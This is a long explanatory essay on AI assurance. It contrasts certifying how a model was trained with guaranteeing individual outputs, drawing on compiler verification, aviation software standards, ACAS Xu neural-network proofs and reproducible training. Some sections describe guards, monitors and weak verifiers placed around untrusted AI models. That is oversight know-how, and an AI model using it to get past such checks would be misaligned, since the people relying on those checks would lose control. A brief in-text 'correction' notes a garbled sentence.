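# Certifying how an AI model was trained versus guaranteeing its individual outputs

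## What can be certified: a training run, a model or a single answer

AI assurance means giving people good reason to trust a system they did not build. *Mind the Gap*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, defines it broadly as a collection of techniques for measuring the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of AI products, services, organisations or professionals. Two kinds of technique matter here. Process assurance is evidence that developers built a model in a stated way, covering its data, code, training steps, tests and decisions. A per-output guarantee is a justified statement about an individual answer, either a bound on its chance of error or a proof that it is correct.

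An inspector who approves a dairy provides process assurance, while a laboratory that tests one bottle of milk provides something closer to a per-output guarantee. A well-run dairy can still ship a bad bottle, and much of the difficulty with AI systems is that a well-trained model can likewise produce a bad output.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers start with random weights and an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The training program runs a passage through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, and compares these probabilities with the actual next token. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. After many such updates,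 the model predicts text well. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, stress that training lets the network use any correlation that helps the prediction, and that the result is billions of weights with no features defined in advance.

Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the updates on smaller, more carefully chosen data, such as sample conversations, human ratings of answers, or problems that a program can score.

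To answer a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce different answers. A statement about the model concerns the vast number of answers it could give, of which any single answer is one random draw.

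### Four kinds of claim

In the table below, M is a model, x is an input and M(x) is the model's answer.

| Claim | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process claim | Procedure P, run on data D, produced the weights of M | The developer trained this model on these files with this code, after deleting patient records |
| Average claim | If x comes from distribution Q, the probability that M(x) is wrong is at most e | On questions like last month's, at most one answer in 1,000 is wrong |
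| Region claim | For every x in region R, M(x) has property S | For every request on this list of topics, the output is a valid form |
| Single-answer claim | y is a correct answer to x | 17 × 23 is a correct factorisation of 391 |

A claim about how a model was trained is a claim about the past. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), uses "verification" for confirming claims about events that have already occurred, and "validation" for confirming that something is plausible for an intended use. Buyers usually care about the intended use, but the argument connecting the training process to that use is often missing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for assessing both how a team made a system and what resulted. The paper states that the framework does not attempt to show that good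 process causes good outcomes, and relies on the common premise that process shapes behaviour. That premise is reasonable, but it can't establish that a particular answer is correct. A developer could train a medical model exactly as declared, on an out-of-date dosing table, and the claim about its training would still be true when the model gave wrong doses.

A claim about a model's average accuracy does concern its behaviour. Suppose a model answers 99.9% of questions correctly and gives 10 million answers a day. The expected number of wrong answers is 10,000 a day. If errors are independent, the daily count will rarely differ from this by more than a few hundred, so the operator can forecast the total but can't tell from the average which answers are wrong. The errors could also be concentrated in one subject. If 1% of the questions (100,000 a day) concern drug doses, all the errors could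 fall there, and one dosing answer in ten would be wrong while the overall error rate stayed at 0.1%. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over cases, not for each case or each kind of case.

A bound e on the average error rate also limits the error rate on a single prompt. If a prompt makes up a share p of the traffic, its error probability is at most e/p. With e = 0.001, a prompt that makes up 1% of traffic is answered wrongly at most 10% of the time. For any prompt rarer than one in a thousand, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. In open-ended generation, where a system produces free text, code or actions and many answers are acceptable, almost every prompt is rarer than that.

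The distribution Q matters as much as the error rate. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns designers of algorithms against fitting a solution too closely to one assumption about the inputs, and the warning applies to models whose users change their habits. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no benchmark, whatever its size, can be known to indicate future behaviour. A car that survives a crash at 50 km/h will survive slower ones, they say, because Newton's second law connects the cases, and deep learning has no comparable theory. They imagine a talking toy and a safety test in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe request does, so the toy could pass by reacting to the word alone. They are right about test sets that somebody composes by hand, but their general conclusion is too strong. A random sample of the questions users really ask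 supports an average claim about further questions from the same source without any causal theory, although the claim fails when the source changes. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that a later section explains, depends on this kind of reasoning.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) note in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that expected error is by far the most common objective developers optimise, while safety-critical uses call for a low worst-case error. A region claim is a worst-case claim because it covers the rare inputs in R as well as the common ones, so it is far stronger and far harder to obtain than a claim about expected error. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves performance bounds for a tiny transformer (the network design behind most language models) over all 64⁴ of its valid inputs, about 16.8 million. That is few enough to run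 the model on every input, and the tally of results is itself a proof. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, which is too many to check this way.

A proof can cover more inputs than could be checked one by one when the component is small and its task is exact. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) concerns a small block, used with three language models, that answers yes-or-no questions about chains of statements linking people. In all 23 training runs where the block learned its task, the researchers proved that it never answers yes when the right answer is no, and that it gets every question about two different people right, for inputs of any size, as long as the statements contain no cycle. The proof procedure rejected one block that had failed to learn the task, even though that block got all 3,000 random test cases right when it ran until it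 settled. In use, the language model reads the answer earlier, and at that point the block made errors once a chain reached four statements. The successful proofs take the block's input bits as given, and how accurately the language model reads those bits has been measured but not proved.

None of these claims guarantees that an arbitrary answer is correct. Suppose a model satisfies a region claim and has an error rate well below e, and is then altered to answer one very rare prompt outside R wrongly. The region claim still holds because nothing inside R has changed, and the average claim still holds because one rare prompt barely affects the error rate. An honest training run could also have produced the altered model, since the claim "procedure P produced these weights" does not rule out such an error.

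The property S may be much weaker than truth, so staying inside R does not always help. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a model that begins every sentence with a capital letter, which false sentences can do too. Even this property is hard to establish for all inputs. They class the problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

Conversely, people can sometimes check an answer without knowing who trained the model or how often it errs. If a model gives 17 × 23 as the factorisation of 391, anyone can confirm it by multiplying.

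### Compilers: one proof, or a check on every run

Compiler engineers faced this choice well before language models existed, and they made both options work. A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor executes. A faulty compiler can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect executable, in which case proofs about the source code no longer guarantee how the executable behaves.

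CompCert, a compiler for the C language aimed at critical software, comes with a single proof that covers every program it accepts. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the property as follows, for every source program and every piece of compiled code:

Comp(source) = OK(code) ⇒ source ≈ code

The sign ≈ means, roughly, that the compiled code's observable behavior is what the source program prescribes, provided the source program does not crash or do something undefined. As Leroy admits, a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the formula, so ordinary testing has to show whether CompCert accepts useful programs. In the terms used above, this is a region claim, and an unusually good one, because R contains every program the compiler accepts and the property covers everything a user means by a correct translation. In this case, the general claim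 therefore implies the claim about each output.

In *Translation Validation*, published in 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed to leave the compiler unproved and to check every run. A second program, the validator, compares the source with the code that has just come out:

Validate(source, code) = true ⇒ source ≈ code

If the check fails, the build stops. Some correct translations will fail, because deciding whether a translation is correct is undecidable in general and no validator can recognise them all. According to the lecture notes in Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, proving a compiler correct requires a "white box", probably one written by whoever does the proof, whereas a validator can work on other people's compilers, but its users must hope that it seldom stops their builds. Leroy shows that an untrusted compiler with a proved validator gives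 guarantees as strong as a proved compiler does. He also describes proof-carrying code, in which the compiler delivers a proof with its output and the recipient needs to trust only the proof checker.

Each of these arrangements still requires trusting something. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists what users of CompCert must trust, including the proof checker, Coq, in which critical bugs have been found about once a year; the step that converts the proved code into a runnable program; the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions; and the assembler and linker. All the bugs the paper reports were outside the verified parts. On four processor families, for instance, an incorrect test for overlapping registers made CompCert emit wrong code without any warning. Translation validation removes the need to trust the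 compiler, but users must then trust the validator or its proof. They must also still trust the descriptions of the two languages and everything that happens to the code after the check.

CompCert's record is still impressive. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, a page by the firm that sells CompCert, quotes a compiler-testing team that spent about six CPU-years testing the 2011 development version and found no wrong-code errors. The team had found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler it tried. On 64-bit ARM processors, CompCert's compiled code runs at about 90% of the speed of code from GCC, a standard compiler, at its first level of optimisation, according to the CompCert manual.

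A trained network has no direct counterpart to the CompCert proof. Leroy's compiler consists of 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Each pass has a definite job and each language has a formal meaning, so he could prove the passes correct separately and combine the proofs. A network's weights are not divided into parts with known jobs. Scale is another obstacle, but the lack of a specification seems to me the harder one. Nobody has a formal statement of what counts as a correct answer to an open-ended question, so a proof would have no defined conclusion to establish.

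*Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled: "Scale is a further obstacle, but the lack of a specification is the harder one: for open-ended questions nobody has a formal statement of what a correct answer is, and there would be nothing to write to the right of the arrow."*

One could instead prove the training program correct, but its specification is to reduce prediction error on the training data, so the proof would support a process claim about where the weights came from. Similarly, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that work on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved that computations ran as declared and has seldom established statistical claims about the models.

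Checking each output carries over better. Hammond and Adam-Day study a weak but trusted verifier that questions a strong, untrusted model about code that model has written. In a sound protocol, the verifier has only a small chance of accepting a false statement, whatever the untrusted model does. But their verifiers are themselves neural networks that learn from labelled examples, so their soundness in practice again has to be measured. If people can write a formal specification, a conventional program can check a proof of the answer, as a later section describes.

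### Certificates, audits, tests and documents

Buyers and regulators usually see these claims in a test score, an audit report, a certificate or a document from the developer, rather than in logical form. The four differ in who vouches for them.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing means determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. Running a model on 1,000 medical questions and counting the errors is a test, and it can support a claim about the model's average performance on such questions. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. ISO/IEC allows a company to audit itself, but here "audit" means an examination by an outside party. Usage varies among specialists. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for examining a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and call the wider inquiry "assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing*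 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes a developer's practices and safety claims in an audit, with deep access to non-public information.

In certification, a third party states that an object meets specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC wording of this definition. Its companion entry, *Attestation*, notes that such a statement does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". The value of a certificate depends on what it certifies. The British accreditation body UKAS is developing accreditation for certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. These certificates cover how an organisation runs its AI work and do not assess any model's answers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) left certification of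 AI products out of its scope. It also judged the market too immature for certifying the methods that assurance firms use, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus on method that does not exist.

Developers describe their own work in datasheets, which cover data sets, and in model cards or system cards, which cover a model's properties and risks. Until somebody checks these documents, the process claims and test results in them rest on the developer's word.

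People who want assurance have different decisions to make. Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers. RTAU (2021), a British government blog on responsible technology, adds ministers, who need to know that systems comply with the law, and affected individuals, who need to know enough to exercise their rights. An average claim is enough for an insurer, which can set a premium if it expects 10,000 errors a day at a known mean cost. A hospital choosing between suppliers also wants an average claim, but about its own patients' questions, and it may want process claims about where the training data came from. A patient who reads one dosing answer needs that answer to be right. If the patient hears that the model has passed an audit and takes this as assurance about the dose, that mistake is an example of the "expectations gap", which Brundage and colleagues' glossary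 defines as the difference between what the public believes audits guarantee and the narrower task that auditors actually perform.

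## Aircraft software: approval by process, and proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Regulators approve aircraft software largely on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked it. This has worked very well, so aviation shows what process assurance can achieve. Researchers have also proved region claims (claims about every input in a stated range) for a set of neural networks designed for aircraft, and their work shows what such proofs require.

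### From requirement to code to test

RTCA, an American standards body, issued the current standard for airborne software, DO-178C, in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Engineers first assign the software a level based on how bad the consequences would be if it malfunctioned. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

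| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to some occupants | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
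| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The developer must provide evidence that each objective is met, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check some of the objectives.

Traceability connects this evidence. For example, one requirement might be that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up. Designers break this into more detailed requirements, such as how often to read the altitude and what to do when a reading is missing, and programmers write code for each one. The developer keeps records that link every requirement to its code and tests, in both directions. These records show which requirements have no test and which code serves no requirement. The developer must remove or justify such code.

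Testers derive their tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code the tests exercise, a measure called structural coverage. Suppose the code reads "if the gear is up and the altitude is below 1,000, sound the warning". At level C, one test in which the warning sounds is enough, because it executes every statement. Level B adds a test in which the condition is false. At level A, the tests must show that each half of the condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both halves true, one with only the gear up and one with only the altitude low. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. But tests at 50 feet and 2,000 feet could achieve full structural coverage without revealing that a programmer had typed 100 instead of 1,000.

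### Why nobody tests for a billion hours

DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, but regulators set one for aircraft systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that this rate comes from the requirement that a catastrophic failure be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole service life of all aircraft of a type. That life amounts to 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate must be no worse than about one failure in a billion hours.

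In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, explained why testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one per billion hours (about 114,000 years). A program that fails at a constant rate λ runs for n hours without failing with probability e^(−λn), which falls to 5% only when λn reaches about 3. To be 95% sure of the rate by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure.

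One can ask instead how long a program that has passed its tests will go on working. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after n hours without failure

P(no failure in the next m hours) = n / (n + m)

A program that has run for some number of hours without failing has a one-half chance of running for the same number again. After 10,000 hours without failing, it has about one chance in 100,000 of running for a billion more. Testing for a billion hours would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running side by side, and engineers who fixed a fault would in principle have to start again, since the repaired program is a different one.

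Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian argument to explain how process assurance fills this gap. Software without a critical fault will never fail critically. Suppose the evidence from development makes engineers 95% confident that there is no such fault, and the software then passes n hours of testing without failure. The chance that it runs for another 10n hours without failure is about 96%, even if the remaining 5% of their belief rests on the least favourable failure rate. The formula above, which leaves out the evidence from development, would put that chance at 1 in 11. The first year of service might involve 100,000 flying hours, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start, and each year's experience would then support the next.

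Most of the confidence in this argument comes from the process evidence. The engineers were 95% confident before testing, and the test adds about one percentage point. If they had started at 50%, the worst-case figure would be about 60%. The argument therefore depends on whether following DO-178C justifies 95% confidence, and no feasible amount of testing can settle that.

### Does a good process show that the product is good?

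In its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*, a committee of the US National Academies wanted developers to state exactly which properties their software has and to supply direct evidence for them. It did not accept that following a prescribed process was enough evidence, because a team can complete every step and still deliver a faulty program.

One reply is that DO-178C demands more evidence about the product than its reputation suggests, because the tests run on the program itself and reviewers compare the code with its requirements. Another is the excellent safety record, which Bloomfield and Rushby also cite. But the record can't show how much each of the 71 objectives contributes, or how much is due to cautious companies, backup systems and pilots.

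The committee's objection is strongest where the requirements are wrong. DO-178C checks software against requirements that other engineers have already approved. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were wrong, so better traceability from requirement to code would not have helped.

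### Learning assurance for trained networks

A trained network breaks the link between requirements and code. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the SAE International and EUROCAE drafting committee about a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, contrasts code that people write to meet requirements with a machine-developed design that is "not directly traceable to functional needs". For example, an engineer cannot point to the weight that implements the landing-gear warning. Structural coverage also loses its value, because the program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single test can execute nearly every statement in it.

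The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency proposed to shift the focus to whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and to the learning process and its verification. EASA identified the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on new data.

Suppose a company wants a network to find runways in camera images. The company defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. It collects and labels images from across that domain and sets some aside for testing. After training, it measures performance on the test images and checks how much small disturbances change the results. Engineers then convert the network to run on the aircraft's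 computer and verify that the conversion changed nothing important. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest guidance, calls the operational design domain a "proxy" for traceability, since the developer can no longer link an output to a rule but can show that the input lay within the declared conditions.

This argument is weaker than the one for conventional software. It combines claims about the data and training process with a claim about average performance, and the size of the test set limits how strong the performance claim can be. If 10,000 independent test images produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still about 3 in 10,000. In its slides, the committee acknowledges the change by treating safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error.

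The draft standard limits the consequences by excluding software above level C. Regulators accept about one level C failure per 100,000 flight hours. A hundred copies running continuously would accumulate that many hours in six weeks, so the cap limits machine learning to uses that could conceivably be tested directly. The first issue also covers only supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service.

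None of the new European material is binding yet. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot on their standard, ED-324, and hoped to publish it in June 2026. According to EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, it is still a draft and is now due on 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should follow in June 2027. EASA (2026) lists its proposals in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. The agency published draft specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance, the Concept Paper, in June 2026. Comments on the Concept Paper closed on 12 August, according to EASA's release announcement (EASA, 2026).

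These texts differ on whether they exclude generative models. The ED-324 slides do not mention them by name, but the restriction to supervised learning rules out today's language models in practice, because developers also train those models with reinforcement learning. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the new Concept Paper covers large language models, but with strict limits on how critical their function may be. The Concept Paper is guidance about possible future rules, and an applicant could not obtain approval based on it alone.

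### The ACAS Xu networks

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US National Transportation Library, counts collision avoidance among the uses of machine learning that are promising but hard to certify with confidence. The best-known proofs about a neural network also concern collision avoidance.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original version looks up the right manoeuvre in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together take up a few megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both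 aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each network as having 300 neurons in six layers, with about 13,000 weights. A neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

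In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a program called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Their third property says that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With the distance ρ in feet, the intruder's direction θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second, the property reads:

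1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

This is a region claim. The inputs are real numbers, so the region contains infinitely many cases and nobody could test them all.

To prove the property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score. Every step in the network except the ReLUs is linear, so Reluplex uses the simplex method, a standard technique for linear constraints. It first lets each neuron's output differ from max(0, z), finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, and then repairs the neurons whose outputs are wrong. If repairs to a neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where z is at least 0 and the output equals z, and one where z is at most 0 and the output is 0. The neuron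 is linear in each case. If every case is impossible, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex finishes because it splits a neuron into two cases only when it must, and bounds on the neurons' sums rule out most splits. If Reluplex can show that a neuron's sum is always positive within the region, it doesn't need to check the case where the sum is negative.

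#### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Its output is y = a + b, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the property, because they allow a and b to both equal 1. That cannot happen, since a is positive only when x is positive and b only when x is negative.

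Splitting on the sign of x removes the problem. If x is at least 0, then b = 0 and y = a, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a = 0 and y = b, which is also at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

A better bound can avoid the split altogether. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Hence

y = a + b ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, preserve the link between a and b. Today's leading verifiers use such bounds, compute them for many neurons at once on graphics processors, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

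#### What Katz and colleagues proved

Reluplex proved the third property for all 42 networks the team tested it on, in about eight hours of total computing time. It did not finish checking the seventh property, and it found a counterexample to the eighth, which limits the advice a network may give when the aircraft are far apart in altitude. Individual checks took from seconds to days.

These results were remarkable for 2017, but they fall short of proving the network safe. The third property rules out one piece of bad advice in one narrow situation and does not specify which turn is right. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. The proofs also cover only the network, so if a sensor reports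 the wrong distance, the network may give advice that is right for the reported distance but wrong for the real one.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which tools try to prove or refute properties of networks within a time limit. It still includes 186 questions about ACAS Xu, each with a limit of less than two minutes. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

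Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months by having an AI coding agent write it. It settled 3,108 questions with no recorded wrong answers. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so verifiers' answers cannot always be trusted. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claim that a property holds, so they accept the claim unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Compiler engineers took the same step when they began to trust a validator instead of the compiler.

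The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because much depends on how many inputs may vary. Some of the VGG16 questions allow a change to only one pixel, and one image generator has up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. The two vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have only about 70,000 weights each. To make them easier to verify, their designers cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced one standard component. They classify about 60% of their test images correctly.

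Most of the image questions concern robustness, meaning the network's label must stay the same when every pixel changes slightly. Proving even this takes a lot of computation. The contest report describes a network that was trained to be easy to verify and that classifies small photographs of ten kinds of object. It labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. When each colour value may move by 2 steps out of 255, α,β-CROWN can certify only 66.0% of the images, meaning it proves that the label is both correct and stable. A similar network labels 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% can be certified when each value may move by 8 steps. Across six such networks, one question in twenty was still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

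### Why this does not extend to open-ended generation

A language model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards, but it has about 50 times as many weights as VGG16 and 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Bounds also loosen with each layer, because any slack in one carries into the next. A proof about a whole answer would have to cover every possible continuation, token by token.

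Faster computers and better bounds may reduce that problem, but text would still lack the continuous region of meaningful inputs that a verifier needs. The distance between two aircraft can be any number from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and each value describes a real situation, but there is no sentence halfway between "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets". Prompts also vary in length, and adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

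Ladner and colleagues include one attempt to work around this, the safeNLP benchmark. It uses small classifiers, with about 4,000 weights each, for tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, its designers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier can then prove that the classifier gives the same result everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and another paraphrase could fall outside the box. The guarantee is still useful for a small filter, which a developer could place in front of a larger model.

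The most serious obstacle is the lack of a specification, which also rules out a CompCert-style proof. Katz and colleagues could write their third property in one line because "close", "ahead" and "clear of conflict" have exact meanings in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. No comparable formula defines a good summary of a contract, and two good summaries may share almost no words. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that large networks in general are too complex to verify and lack formal specifications in any case. Robustness is no substitute for a specification, because a perfectly robust model can give the same wrong dose however the patient phrases the question.

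Developers can specify some properties of text exactly, for example that an output is a valid form or contains no card number. If they can write such a property as a program, they can run that program on every output and block the failures, which guarantees the property for each output without any proof about the network. A proof in advance is still worth the effort when there is no time to reject an output or nothing safe to replace it with, as in collision avoidance.

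Proofs about learned components of transformers exist where the task has a specification, as with the family-relations block in *Attention at Absolute Zero*. For every pair of people, the block considers each third person who might link them. It counts the links that pass its learned tests and passes on only yes-or-no comparisons between the counts. Its behaviour therefore reduces to a finite table, which made the proofs possible. Two finite checks on the trained weights determine whether the table gives correct answers for inputs of every size. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has confirmed nine of the 23 proofs. A similar block that carried real-valued numbers from step to step fell to 71% accuracy with 256 facts on a simpler task.

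The designer intended the block to be exact, and "X is an ancestor of Y" has a precise definition. The computation in each step grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the input multiplies it by eight.

### A simple guard around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting a guard beside the network instead of seeking strong assurance of the network itself. The guard is a much simpler component that checks each action the network proposes and takes over if the action is unsafe. Engineers could build the guard by conventional methods and assure it to a high standard, so the process assurance would apply to the guard rather than to the untrusted network.

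Their clearest example is a drone that must stay within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. The safety argument doesn't depend on how the network chooses the route, so the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

Few tasks are this well suited to a guard, because a guard needs an exact rule, reliable information about the situation and a safe action to fall back on. For a self-driving car, reliable information is the hardest of these to get. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software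 to perceive the road would have had the same problem.

Automatic emergency braking avoids this by using a simple sensor, such as radar, and a simple rule. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance for it on a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Its simplicity also makes it crude. The system may brake hard for a cardboard box, it does nothing about a collision from the side, and sudden braking can cause a crash from behind.

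Nuclear plants compensate for crude guards by adding a layer. An operating system runs the plant, a limiting system steps in when conditions drift, and a strongly assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limiting system makes shutdowns rare and doesn't have to guarantee safety. In a car, it could be a second AI system that changes lanes before the emergency brake has to act. It shouldn't be credited with much more than reducing how often the last resort is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two systems' failure rates as if their failures were independent, which would imply that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together only once in 100 million. A situation that causes one system to fail may well cause the other to fail too, and testing can't establish independence at such low rates.

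They are less hopeful about language models, which they think engineers can guard only weakly. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so nobody can list the hazards in advance. They also argue that language models have no model of the world and are therefore completely unpredictable. That goes too far, and they acknowledge in the same paper that implicit models may emerge from training. The case for guards doesn't depend on models being completely unpredictable. If a company lets an AI agent pay invoices, ordinary banking software can refuse any payment above £500 or to an unknown account, whatever the agent's reasons. This guard works like the drone's boundary and is just as limited, since it can't check whether a £400 invoice is genuine.

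A guard can be stronger when the output can be checked more rigorously, for example by proving that generated code is correct. EASA already accepts this principle for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification (formal approval for such use) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

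## Proving that a language model was trained as declared

Aviation authorities can inspect a manufacturer's records and question its engineers, but people who use a language model usually have only the developer's word about what data and code went into it. Several research groups have looked for ways to provide evidence that outsiders can check. Their methods provide process assurance, because they support the claim that procedure P, run on data D, produced the weights of M.

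### Publishing everything

The simplest method is to publish the data, the training code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so anyone can repeat the run and compare the results. The research group EleutherAI published checkpoints of its Pythia models and the exact order in which the training program read the data.

Repeating a training run will usually produce slightly different weights, even if everyone is honest. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small processors and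 may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Different GPU models also split the sum differently. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the differences can build up.

Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports the slowdown for a Llama model with 7 billion weights trained on eight GPUs. Training slowed by 1.6% on passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% on passages of 8,192. Frontier developers also split individual layers across several GPUs. For large messages between those GPUs, the only deterministic settings the team found lose 64% or 89% of the communication bandwidth.

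Even when the order is fixed, chips occasionally corrupt a value without reporting an error, roughly once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so it could contain hundreds of these errors, and a repeat run would not reproduce them.

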